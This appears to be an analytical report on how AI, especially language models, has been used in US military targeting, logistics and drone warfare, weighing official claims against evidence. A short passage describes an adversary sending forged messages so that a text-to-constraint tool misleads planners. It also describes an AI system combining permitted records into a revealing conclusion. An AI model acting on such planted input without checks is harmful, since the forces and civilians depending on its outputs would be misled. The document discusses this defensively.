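Only one published number isolates what language models add. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. No published test supports this estimate, and the official's agency helped build Maven by producing its image-recognition models.

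Defenders of the technology can answer that average strike rates don't measure its main benefit. A headquarters can list bridges and bunkers months ahead, but a missile launcher that leaves its shelter may be gone within minutes. Cooper says AI cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, which could decide whether a strike on such a launcher is possible. To judge this argument, we would need to know how many of the 13,000 targets were found during the war rather than before it, and how many US forces would have missed without AI. Language models probably helped staffs reorder their target lists for more than five weeks with fewer people, but there is much less support for the claim that they made the first day of the campaign possible.

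### Did more strikes bring the result the US wanted?

According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Cooper says the United States met its military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. He is judging his own campaign, and his claim concerns military capacity. A political result depends on what Iran's leaders do with their remaining forces and whether they rebuild what they lost. Evidence is lacking that the faster pace of strikes won a political concession.

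US officials plausibly argue that rapid strikes kept Iran from repairing its forces. But a faster campaign also runs out of the most valuable targets sooner, after which each extra strike achieves less. Perhaps the most politically important strike, which killed Iran's supreme leader, was Israeli.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further, arguing that the models are so inaccurate that the emphasis on speed is "a cover for indiscriminate targeting." Her concern is reasonable, but public evidence can't settle the point because the Pentagon has released no error rates for targeting in Iran.

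### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Middle East Eye reports 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while Breaking Defense reports at least 175. US officials told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible.

The best-supported explanation for the strike on the school is out-of-date intelligence. The school had once been part of the base, and US maps did not show that it had long since become a civilian building. RUSI also attributes the strike to faulty old data and regards it as a human error.

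AI's part in the strike is much less certain. Klare calls it unclear, yet he cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. RUSI thinks AI tools were "almost certainly" involved at some stage, perhaps in tracking the target or matching a weapon to it, but offers no evidence specific to this strike. It is not publicly known whether a language model proposed the school as a target, ranked it or summarised its file.

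These accounts could all be true. Suppose an old record wrongly lists a building as barracks. Image recognition confirms that a building stands there, and a language model turns the record into a convincing description of a military target. An officer now has three items that seem to agree, but only the old record is evidence of how the building is used. A person made the mistake, but the software has made it harder to notice. An officer can catch it by asking when the building's use was last checked. Whether officers do this under pressure depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too easily.

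### What happened when Maven reached Somalia

Stanley argues that people and machines can reduce deadly errors by checking each other's work. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of US strikes in Somalia during Maven's early years, gives some reason to doubt this. It was published by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Maven's image recognition arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at a base used by US special forces. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it.

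This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The US military keeps secret which strikes used the software, so Shabibi could not compare them with other strikes. Civilian harm could have risen because commanders struck more often, followed looser rules or chose different targets after 2017. Better reporting of casualties could also have raised the numbers. The finding still weakens the claim that AI makes strikes safer, because a large improvement should have been visible unless other changes hid it.

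The analysis also concerns image recognition from years before Maven had a language model. Shabibi describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven could detect the vehicle but could not identify the people inside. A language model could add information from reports about the area, but this would help only if a report identified the men.

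### The Venezuela raid and the warnings to pilots

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid in January 2026. CSIS cites reports that US forces used Claude through an unspecified Palantir system, while Gungor cites a press report that names Maven. The public accounts don't explain what Claude did. It could have summarised intercepted messages or compared routes, but the raid's success isn't evidence that it did either.

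Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May that nine crew members had used AI "bots" since the first day of the Iran war to warn aircraft of threats. Aircrews often can't receive top-secret intelligence directly. According to *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), the bots convert the relevant parts to the lower "Secret" level and send them to cockpits and drone control stations in two or three seconds, which took people 20 to 30 minutes.

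It isn't clear that this was general-purpose AI, because Seck refers only to "machine learning tools". A language model could rewrite a report to omit how the information was obtained. But if the reports follow a fixed format, simpler software could extract the location and type of a threat just as quickly.

Whatever technology the tool uses, saving time matters more when warning aircrews than in most planning. A jet flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers about 270 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a warning that arrives 20 minutes late may be about a missile battery the crew has already passed. Conley said his command had data indicating the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft". To check this, outsiders would need to know how many crews changed course because of a warning and how many of those crews Iran would otherwise have shot down.

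## How does it help to move and supply forces?

Moving supplies is largely an optimisation problem. Planners have a limited number of pallets, aircraft and runways, and they want the loads and routes that meet the most needs in the fewest flying hours. Ordinary software has handled such problems for decades. *Improving Utilization of Air Force Cargo Aircraft* describes DMES, a program that ran on a small off-the-shelf computer and worked out how to fit cargo into aircraft. In three exercises it cut the hours staff spent on load planning by 90%, and during the US invasion of Grenada in 1983 it saved more than $2.5 million in flying costs. *Optimizing Military Airlift* (Baker, Morton and colleagues, 2002) describes a much larger program that routes cargo and passengers between continents with a given fleet.

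Some developers still leave language models out of their tools. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that ARTIV, a newer tool for planning airlifts, has no chatbot features because these take too much data and computing power. Its makers say a run takes five to ten minutes.

A language model can solve a small transport problem, but a solver (a program that searches for the best plan) does it more reliably and can handle thousands of routes. The model is more useful before and after the calculation. A solver needs numbers, but the news that changes a supply plan often arrives as text, such as a diplomatic cable or an email from a port. A model can read the text and work out which number has to change. It can also match records that describe the same item differently, such as "pump, hydraulic" in one database and "hyd pump assy" in another. It can write the short program that passes the data to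 the solver, and summarise the result for a commander.

### An example: two depots and two bases

Suppose depot D1 holds 30 pallets and depot D2 holds 20, while bases B1 and B2 need 25 each. Write x11 for the number of pallets flown from D1 to B1, x12 for D1 to B2, and so on. The solver has to make the total flying time as small as possible:

2·x11 + 4·x12 + 3·x21 + 1·x22

The plan also has to stay within certain limits. D1 can send at most 30 pallets (x11 + x12 ≤ 30) and D2 at most 20 (x21 + x22 ≤ 20). Each base must receive 25 (x11 + x21 = 25 and x12 + x22 = 25), and no quantity can be negative. The lowest possible total is 90 hours, and none of the work so far requires a language model.

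Then an embassy reports, in one sentence on the third page of a long cable, that a neighbouring country has closed its airspace. This rules out flights from D1 to B1. The model finds the sentence, identifies the route and adds the constraint x11 = 0, and the solver runs again.

At first the solver finds that no plan is possible, because B1 needs 25 pallets and can now get supplies only from D2, which has 20. Someone has to allow a shortage. If the commander's first priority is to deliver as many pallets as possible and the second is to minimize flying hours, the solver finds the plan in the last column.

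| | Hours per pallet | Pallets before the closure | Pallets after the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 to B1 | 2 | 25 | 0 (closed) |
| D1 to B2 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| D2 to B1 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| D2 to B2 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Total delivered | | 50 | 45 |
| Total flying hours | | 90 | 160 |

B1 ends up five pallets short, and five pallets stay at D1. All four quantities change although only one route closed. A planner who cancelled the closed route and kept the rest of the old plan would leave B1 with nothing.

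The calculation also has to include the commander's priorities. A common method is to add a penalty, in flying hours, for each pallet that doesn't arrive. After the closure, delivering a pallet to B1 adds six flying hours: two because D2 is farther from B1 than from B2, and four to replace the pallet at B2 from D1. The solver would therefore send B1 nothing if the penalty were five hours per missing pallet, and all 45 pallets if it were seven. The right number depends on what happens to the troops at B1 if they run out, so an officer should set it rather than accept the default the model writes into the program.

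If the model misreads the cable, the solver's output may not reveal the error. Suppose the model closes the route from D2 to B1 instead. The original plan never used that route, so the solver returns the same 90-hour plan, with 25 pallets on the route that is really closed. One easy safeguard is to show an officer the sentence from the cable next to the constraint that the model derived from it.

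Real messages are harder to translate into constraints. In late March 2026 Spain closed its airspace to US aircraft involved in the war against Iran. It had already refused them the use of the bases at Rota and Morón. AVweb's *Spain Bars U.S. Iran-Related Military Flights From Its Airspace* notes that emergencies remained exempt, and that bombers and other aircraft based at Fairford in England might have to fly farther west over the Atlantic or cross France. A correct constraint would therefore depend on each flight's purpose as well as its route.

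### DART and the claim that it repaid decades of AI funding

The best-known success of AI in military supply came long before language models. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States had to move a large force to Saudi Arabia. According to Hedberg (2002), Ted Kral, a programme manager at the technology company BBN, had the idea of using AI to help people plan the movement of troops and equipment from Europe. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the resulting Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART).

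People still wrote the transport plans. DART combined databases with analysis routines to check that a plan was feasible, for instance that there were enough ships for the cargo. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, write that these checks used to take four days and DART routinely finished them within hours. They call DART the first major operational use of AI by a military.

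Accounts of DART often say that it repaid decades of AI funding, but they differ on whose funding. According to Hedberg, Victor Reis, director of DARPA, said that DART had paid back all of the agency's 30 years of AI investment in a few months. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) cites an August 1994 US Commerce Department report for the bigger claim that DART repaid everything the US government had spent on AI research over 30 years.

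Both versions imply very large savings. Fikes and Garvey say DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to just one programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983. Some of that money went on computer hardware rather than AI, but DART would probably still have had to save hundreds of millions of dollars. Savings that large are possible in a deployment as big as the one for the Gulf War. However, Tate gives no figure for them, and Reis led the agency that had funded the tool. Fikes and Garvey wrote their history to highlight DARPA's influence on AI, so they had good reason to repeat the claim, yet they mention only "significant savings". Without a calculation to support it, the claim is best treated as an anecdote. The cut from four days to hours is more believable, though that figure also comes from DARPA.

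A later program from the same research effort, the Barrel Allocator, scheduled aircraft and crews for the Air Force's airlift command. Requests usually exceeded the aircraft available. Fikes and Garvey explain that a human planner could then relax a less important constraint, often because of something the program didn't know, and see what schedule resulted. A language model could now find some of that knowledge in messages and reports. The older kind of software is still in service. BBN now belongs to the defence company RTX, and RTX's *Planning, Modeling & Logistics* lists two BBN planning programs that US Transportation Command uses.

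### Transportation Command in the Iran war

US Transportation Command (Transcom) moves troops and cargo for all the American commands and evacuates the sick and wounded. When the war against Iran began, its leaders brought data scientists and engineers onto the floor of its operations centre for the first time. Staff brought them problems, and the specialists had 24 hours to build a first working version of a tool. The team made about 33 apps in the first two weeks, according to Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). All of them ran in the Maven Smart System.

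Samuelson says in the same interview that about half of the 33 apps are still in use. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) found no second source for the number of apps. Both figures and the claimed time savings come from the command itself, and Samuelson has an interest in presenting his team's work as a success.

One tool did the reading step from the depot example. It read hundreds of pages of incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect Transcom, such as reports of restrictions on bases or overflights. A language model probably saves the most time on this step. If a cable waits three hours for a reader and the solver then runs for ten minutes, faster reading can save far more time than a faster solver.

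Another tool gave the commander, General Randall Reed, a summary of the previous day's movements, including how many were late, in about 15 seconds. Samuelson said this used to take "a team of probably four to five people hours". He may have meant four to five person-hours in total, or several hours for each of four or five people. If he meant the first, the tool saves a little over half of one person's working day, which is useful but small for a global command. The 15 seconds don't include checking the summary. A database query should count the late flights, and the model should only put the result into words, because a model counting from a long list of records can miss some.

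Transcom also used AI agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access. The Vanguard USA attributes this to a July report in Air & Space Forces Magazine and gives no details of the method. An agent could plausibly look up runway lengths, parking space and fuel stocks at alternative airfields, then list the ones that suit a given aircraft. But the databases might not show whether the host government would let the aircraft land, which was the obstacle in Spain's case.

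Other tools predicted demand from data on munitions use, and filled gaps in the data on fuel and on the condition of aircraft and watercraft. Filling gaps is risky if the screen doesn't show which figures are estimates, because a planner might send aircraft to refuel at an airfield without knowing that its fuel stock is a guess.

It is uncertain how much of this came from language models, because the 33 apps include dashboards, some of which may not need AI. Samuelson gives much of the credit to seating the engineers beside the people they served and to Maven's data layer, which links records to the real aircraft, bases and cargo they describe. Reed was even less specific in April. DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) quotes him crediting "some 'smart' systems of various kinds" with speeding up decisions,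 while the command sent aircraft through other airfields and spread its fuel over more sites.

None of these accounts shows that supplies arrived sooner. Transcom should be able to find out, since it already counts late movements in its summary. It could publish the share of movements that arrived late before and after the tools came into use, along with the time it took to replan flights after an airfield closed. The war also changed the workload, so any difference might not be due to the tools.

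### Making supply harder to predict

In September Reed argued that efficiency had become a weakness, because just-in-time supply systems follow regular patterns that an enemy can use AI to find and attack. Reed wants AI to "randomize routes", according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026).

The depot example shows how much flying time this would add. Before the closure, the plan with the fewest flying hours always sends 25 pallets from D1 to B1, and an enemy who knows the stocks and distances can work that out. Each pallet the planner moves off this route adds four flying hours, because the other three flows have to change too. Sending 20 pallets that way instead of 25 raises the total from 90 hours to 110. The extra hours may be worth it if they save a convoy or an aircraft. But a solver and a random-number generator can produce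 such plans without a language model.

Reed also warned that enemies could manipulate the algorithms and lead staff into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". An enemy could do this by sending false messages to a tool that turns messages into constraints. In the example, a forged cable reporting that the route from D1 to B1 was closed would add 70 flying hours and leave B1 five pallets short. An officer would have to confirm the closure through a second channel, which would use up some of the time the tool saved.

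Supply units near the front may also lose their connection to the data centre that runs the model. Legion Intelligence, an American company, sells a laptop-sized system that it says switches to open-weight models stored on the device when the connection fails (Military Embedded Systems, *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system*, 2026). A local model can keep answering questions, but its stock figures will be as old as the last update.

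### Spare parts and maintenance

Predictive maintenance means replacing a part shortly before it is likely to fail. Software estimates how long the part will last by comparing readings such as temperature and vibration with those from earlier failures. This work is mostly statistics, but a language model can turn mechanics' written notes into data, so that "vibration again, replaced seal" counts as a second failure of the same seal. It can also help a technician look up parts and fill in work orders. Legion sells a package of agents for these two tasks.

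Poor records are often the main obstacle to using AI in military supply. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes supplies for the US armed forces, handles roughly 13 billion transactions and supports $55 billion to $60 billion of supply-chain activity a year. Its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, told a conference in October 2026 that the agency was still working towards a single authoritative source of data, so that staff would not have to consult several systems. MeriTalk (2026) reports that inconsistent practices within the agency have also made information hard to share and use.

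These problems directly affect forecasts. If two depots record the same pump under different names, the software counts two items in low demand instead of one that is running short. A language model could propose merging the two records, but someone has to check its proposals. If it got one in a thousand wrong across 13 billion transactions, 13 million errors would remain.

Even perfect records would not remove the second limit, the time it takes to get parts. Roberts said that some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, produce and deliver. Suppose an air force has 20 spares of a part that takes two years to obtain, and uses ten a year in peacetime. The stock lasts until a new order arrives. If war triples the rate of use to 30 a year, the stock lasts only eight months, so an order placed on the first day of the war would still leave the force without spares for 16 months. To avoid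 that gap, the air force would have to place a larger order at least 16 months before the war, and vibration sensors cannot help it predict when a war will start.

Better prediction can still show which squadron will need the remaining spares first, and which aircraft to repair before they break down far from a workshop. The agency hopes to use it to spot shortages early enough to buy ahead. Where demand is steady, that could bring an order forward by months or even years, but it can't make a factory produce the part faster, and the same applies to munitions. Roberts described the agency's plans but gave no results, so it is too early to say how many shortages better forecasts have prevented.

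### When harmless records reveal a weakness

Better forecasts need data from many sources in one place, which creates a security problem. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example at a conference in November, MeriTalk reported. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, and protects each one properly. Someone then asks the system which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer lists the force's weak points, although no single document contained that list.

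Lee's company sells security products, and he did not describe a real incident. But his reasoning is sound. People could combine records this way before AI, but a language model makes it much quicker and requires no skill in data analysis from the user. Checking each document against the user's permissions doesn't solve the problem, because a user may be allowed to see every document but not be cleared for the conclusion. The software would also have to check the answer before showing it. A strict check could block a forecast that a supply officer needs, such as which base will run out of fuel first, because an enemy would want to know that too.

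## What does it add to drones?

A drone is a vehicle that flies, sails or drives with no one on board. Different software does each of its jobs, though news reports often use the term "AI drone" as if a single program ran it. General-purpose AI has so far added little on board small attack drones in flight. It can do more beforehand, when people write the software and give the orders.

| Function | What usually does it today | Where a general-purpose model could help |
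|---|---|---|
| Flying | An autopilot that corrects the motors hundreds of times a second | Writing and fixing the code |
| Navigating without satellite signals | Software that compares camera images with a stored map or measures the drone's own motion | Writing and fixing the code |
| Recognising objects | A small image-recognition model | Labelling training pictures, describing an unusual scene |
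| Terminal guidance | Tracking software that steers towards an object in the camera image | Very little so far |
| Coordinating with other drones | Fixed rules and optimisation software | Breaking a commander's aim into tasks |
| Receiving orders | A joystick, a map and menus | Turning speech or text into tasks |

Delay is one reason for this division. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres every second. A small recognition model that processes 30 images a second gets a new image about every metre. If a language model took two seconds to answer, the drone would fly 56 metres, far enough to miss a truck.

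Power and weight also limit which models a drone can carry. If a small drone draws 500 watts in flight, a 10-watt computer shortens the flight by about 2%. A server that runs frontier models can draw 10,000 watts, 20 times as much as the whole drone, and weighs more than the drone could lift. The model could run in a data centre and send instructions by radio, but then jamming would cut the link. An attack drone often loses its signal near the target even without jamming, because it drops behind trees or a hill.

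Smaller open-weight models ease these limits but don't remove them. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes. A recognition model with three million parameters at eight bits each takes up three megabytes, less than a thousandth of that. A large aircraft or boat can carry the bigger model and often has time to wait for its output. A patrol boat watching a distant ship can take two seconds, or even two minutes, to identify it.

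### Four ways in

Engineers most commonly start with a civilian vision model that can already pick out edges, shapes and everyday objects. They train it further on pictures of military vehicles, which takes far fewer pictures than starting from scratch, and shrink it to fit on a small computer. The result is purpose-built software derived from a general-purpose model. In a prominent example of on-board AI, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025 with drones hidden in trucks. The SBU said that drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route with the help of AI. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated about half as many. Neither number measures the AI's contribution, because most of the drones may have kept their signal.

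Models can also write the drone's software. In 2025, Peter Burke, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, had commercial models write a complete control station for a drone. The program was about 10,000 lines long and took him roughly 100 hours, which he estimated was a twentieth of the effort a comparable hand-written project had needed. Several attempts failed when the program grew too long for the model to process at once. This was one engineer with a civilian drone, but writing software is how general-purpose AI could matter soonest at the front, where drone software has to adapt as both sides keep changing their jamming and camouflage.

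Suppose the enemy changes its methods every six weeks and a software update takes four weeks, one to write the code and three for flight tests. The drones then work well for two weeks out of six. A model that writes the code instantly would raise this to three. To gain more, the developers would have to test faster. Skipping the tests would be risky, because an update that improves tracking in snow may worsen it in mud.

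A third approach is to give drones orders in ordinary language. In a 2025 experiment called UAV-VLA, a system took satellite images and a typed request, found the objects mentioned and drew up a flight plan. Its routes differed in length from human-made ones by 22%, and its average error in locating objects was about 34 metres. That accuracy is good enough for sending a camera drone to look at a building but far too low for a strike on it.

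The most ambitious approach uses a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *CognitiveDrone*, another 2025 experiment, trained such a model on more than 8,000 simulated flights and tested whether it could recognise people, understand symbols and solve simple reasoning tasks while flying. The model succeeded 59.6% of the time, compared with 31.3% for an earlier model built for drone racing. Adding a second model to simplify the instructions first raised the rate to 77.2%. Even this version failed almost a quarter of the simulated tasks, which included no jamming or enemy fire.

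In a call for proposals, US special operations forces listed agents and vision-language-action models for "more sophisticated autonomous behaviors", and generative AI to produce simulations and extra training data, according to DefenseScoop. The call shows what they want to buy, but a system that works in combat may be years away. Simulation looks like the easier use because a slow model does no harm there.

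### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Terminal guidance has the strongest record of these functions, and it mostly relies on small purpose-built software. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone flies it by watching video from its camera. When a vehicle appears, the pilot marks it on the screen. The software tracks that part of the image from frame to frame and steers to keep it centred, even if the signal drops out. The software doesn't have to identify the target because the pilot has already done so.

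The best-known figures come from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Her research drew on interviews with people in Ukraine's drone programme, many of whom have reason to think well of it, rather than a controlled trial. Crews using autonomous navigation may also have been better trained or had easier targets. Comparable figures for Russian drones are lacking.

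The baseline is also uncertain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, depending on the sector of the front and the pilot's skill. The remaining 20% to 40% is higher than Bondar's 10% to 20%.

The difference affects the average cost of a hit, which is the price of a drone divided by the hit rate. The prices and rates below are illustrative.

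| Case | Price per drone | Hit rate | Cost per hit | Drones for 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | $500 | 20% | $2,500 | 500 |
| No guidance, better pilots | $500 | 40% | $1,250 | 250 |
| $200 guidance unit | $700 | 70% | $1,000 | 143 |
| $200 unit, enemy has adapted | $700 | 40% | $1,750 | 250 |
| $1,500 guidance unit | $2,000 | 70% | $2,857 | 143 |

A $200 unit makes the drone 40% more expensive, so it lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by more than 40%, for example from 20% to above 28%. If Bondar's figures are even roughly right, the increase is well above that. For pilots who already hit 40% of the time, the saving shrinks to $250 per hit.

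The price in the last row is realistic for some equipment. In July 2025 Auterion, a drone-software company, announced that it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract worth nearly $50 million, or about $1,500 per kit if the whole sum paid for kits. Adding such a kit to a $500 drone would raise the cost per hit even at a 70% hit rate. It could still be worth buying if pilots are scarcer than money. If each flight takes half an hour, guidance cuts the flying time needed for 100 hits from 250 hours to about 72.

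Watling and Reynolds found that most drones that hit armoured vehicles failed to destroy them. Guidance doesn't make the warhead bigger, but it may help if it can steer the drone towards a weak spot.

Both sides have adapted. Smoke, nets and camouflage can make the software lose its target, and nets over roads or metal cages around vehicles stop a drone whether a person or a program steers it. Many units also use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which Russia was the first to use widely. Radio jamming can't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact without any AI, but the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. Units therefore choose between the cable and terminal guidance based on distance, terrain and price.

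### What makes a group of drones a swarm?

A swarm is a group of drones that divide a task among themselves and adjust when something changes, without a person steering each one. A large group of drones isn't necessarily a swarm. Light shows fly more than 10,000 drones at once, but a computer works out each drone's path beforehand. Russia has sent hundreds of long-range attack drones against Ukraine in one night, but most flew planned routes. A good test is to remove one drone during the mission. In a swarm, another drone takes over its task, while in a formation the task goes undone until an operator steps in.

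To pass this test, the drones need a roughly common picture of where they are and what they have found, and a way to divide tasks and avoid collisions. Both must keep working when messages get lost. If every drone communicates directly with every other, ten drones need 45 links and 100 drones need 4,950. Designers therefore usually let each drone communicate only with its neighbours, but information then takes longer to spread, and two drones may briefly have different pictures.

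Coordination lets the same number of drones hit more targets. Suppose ten drones attack ten targets and each drone has a 70% chance of hitting the one it chooses. If they divide up the targets, they hit seven on average. If each picks a target at random, some pick the same one, and they hit about five. A short auction program can divide up the targets by having each drone report its distance to every target and assigning each target to the nearest free drone. A language model would be slower and less reliable at this.

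The best combat evidence so far is on a small scale. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian troops had used software from a local company, Swarmer, more than 100 times. A typical mission had three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. People set the target area, and the drones worked out among themselves when each would attack. Three people ran a mission that would otherwise have taken nine. The unit had used up to eight drones together, and the company had tested 25. These missions were much smaller and simpler than an operation in which hundreds of drones search, share out targets and regroup under jamming.

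### The Pentagon's contest for voice and text control

General-purpose AI fits better one level up, between the commander and the group of drones. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, opened a contest for software that lets one person direct many different drones. The software, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO), is meant to turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine action, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the autonomous warfare group at the time, wanted commanders to state the effects, limits, timing and priorities "through plain language".

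Suppose an officer says, "Watch the road north of the village until dark, stay west of the river, and tell me first about anything with a gun on it." A language model can turn this into an area, an end time, a boundary and a priority. Ordinary software then picks the drones, checks their batteries and plans routes that don't cross. The autopilots fly the drones. The model has several seconds for its part because the drones don't depend on it to avoid crashing.

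The weak point is the model's translation of orders. "North of the village" could mean the next 500 metres of road or the next five kilometres, and the model may pick one without asking. If it gets 95% of orders right and an officer gives 20 a day, about one a day will be wrong. The software can reduce the danger by showing its interpretation on a map and waiting for approval. That works well for a patrol, but it takes time that a crew under attack may not have.

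Whether one operator can run a whole fleet also depends on how often the drones need attention. If each one needs 30 seconds every five minutes, one person can supervise ten. If five of the ten find something at the same moment, the last waits two minutes. Better language control shortens the time spent giving orders, but not the time needed to look at a picture and decide whether the people in it are soldiers.

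The contest could produce useful evidence on both points. It eliminates companies over rounds of increasing difficulty and offers awards of up to $100 million in total. Evaluators test the software live with operators and different vehicles. In November the department announced that the programme had advanced (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026), but it will publish results only when the contest ends. The most useful results would be how many drones one person handled, how many orders the software misunderstood, and what happened when the radio link failed.

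### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom), to spread drones and robots across the US armed forces. It is to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over equipment and careers that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports his view that Ukraine shows the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", rather than any one type of drone.

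Emil Michael also has good reason to worry about the number of US drones. He said the US stockpile had grown from about 1,000 drones made under the previous administration to about 500,000, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. Ukraine expects to build eight to ten million drones this year. If the United States used drones as fast as Ukraine builds them, its stockpile would last about three weeks.

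The command does not exist yet. Owen West, who took leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, are preparing it through a one-year effort called Project Agincourt. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that they aim to have a nominee for commander by 7 January and a first working capability by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs a law from Congress. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if no law passes, but this would probably leave the command weaker than Hegseth described. The command is separate from the Southcom Autonomous Warfare Command, which the US military headquarters for Latin America began setting up in April, as DefenseScoop reported.

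AutoWarCom could help bring general-purpose AI to drones by putting operators and engineers together, much as Transcom did with its apps. A model that writes code is more useful when a crew can report a fault to a programmer in the next room than when the report spends a month in a procurement office. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Hegseth wants to try out systems in realistic exercises "and, when possible, combat". Combat is the most realistic test, but any faults it exposes could injure or kill soldiers and civilians.

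### The Government Accountability Office's review

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked at how carefully the department builds such systems. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the department's "Responsible AI" rules and ten projects, including automatic target recognition and agents. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, but officials thought the true number was probably higher.

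The ten projects fit the division of labour described above. According to *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, they include sensors to help the Army's planned XM30 combat vehicle detect and track enemy drones, and target recognition for the Navy's uncrewed boats. Special Operations Command is building CHAOS, a system to make air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together. The article mentions a large language model only for a Cyber Command project that combines information from many sources. The Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents that would help small units cut off from their headquarters.

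GAO surveyed one official about each project between June and August 2025. Six said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said theirs had not. An office may have found no risks because it didn't look for them. In four projects, none of the requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Seven officials expected the system's output to be monitored continuously after deployment, and three did not know whether it would be, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

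Monitoring is especially important for target recognition, because a model trained on pictures from one war may do worse when the enemy changes its camouflage. Without monitoring, the first sign of the decline might be a run of missed targets or a strike on the wrong vehicle.

GAO warned that ten cases can't represent the whole department. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some projects were at an early stage and that the principles come from a memo, not a binding instruction. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. The survey took place before Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, so it doesn't cover the effects of his push for speed.

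The office responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department agreed to GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and give the council that coordinates this work a written charter, but had done neither by 22 October. GAO also notes that the January strategy redefined responsible AI to mean using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. A project could therefore meet the new definition by changing its contract, without any improvement in testing.

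### What US rules require of human judgement

The main binding US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban them or require a person to approve each shot. Michael used almost the same words as the directive in his interview, when he called for "appropriate human judgment at every level".

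"Appropriate" is open to interpretation. A commander could exercise judgement by looking at each target, or by sending drones into an area with orders to attack any tank they find there within the next hour. The second approach may be reasonable on a battlefield with no civilians but reckless near a town. The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles, are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

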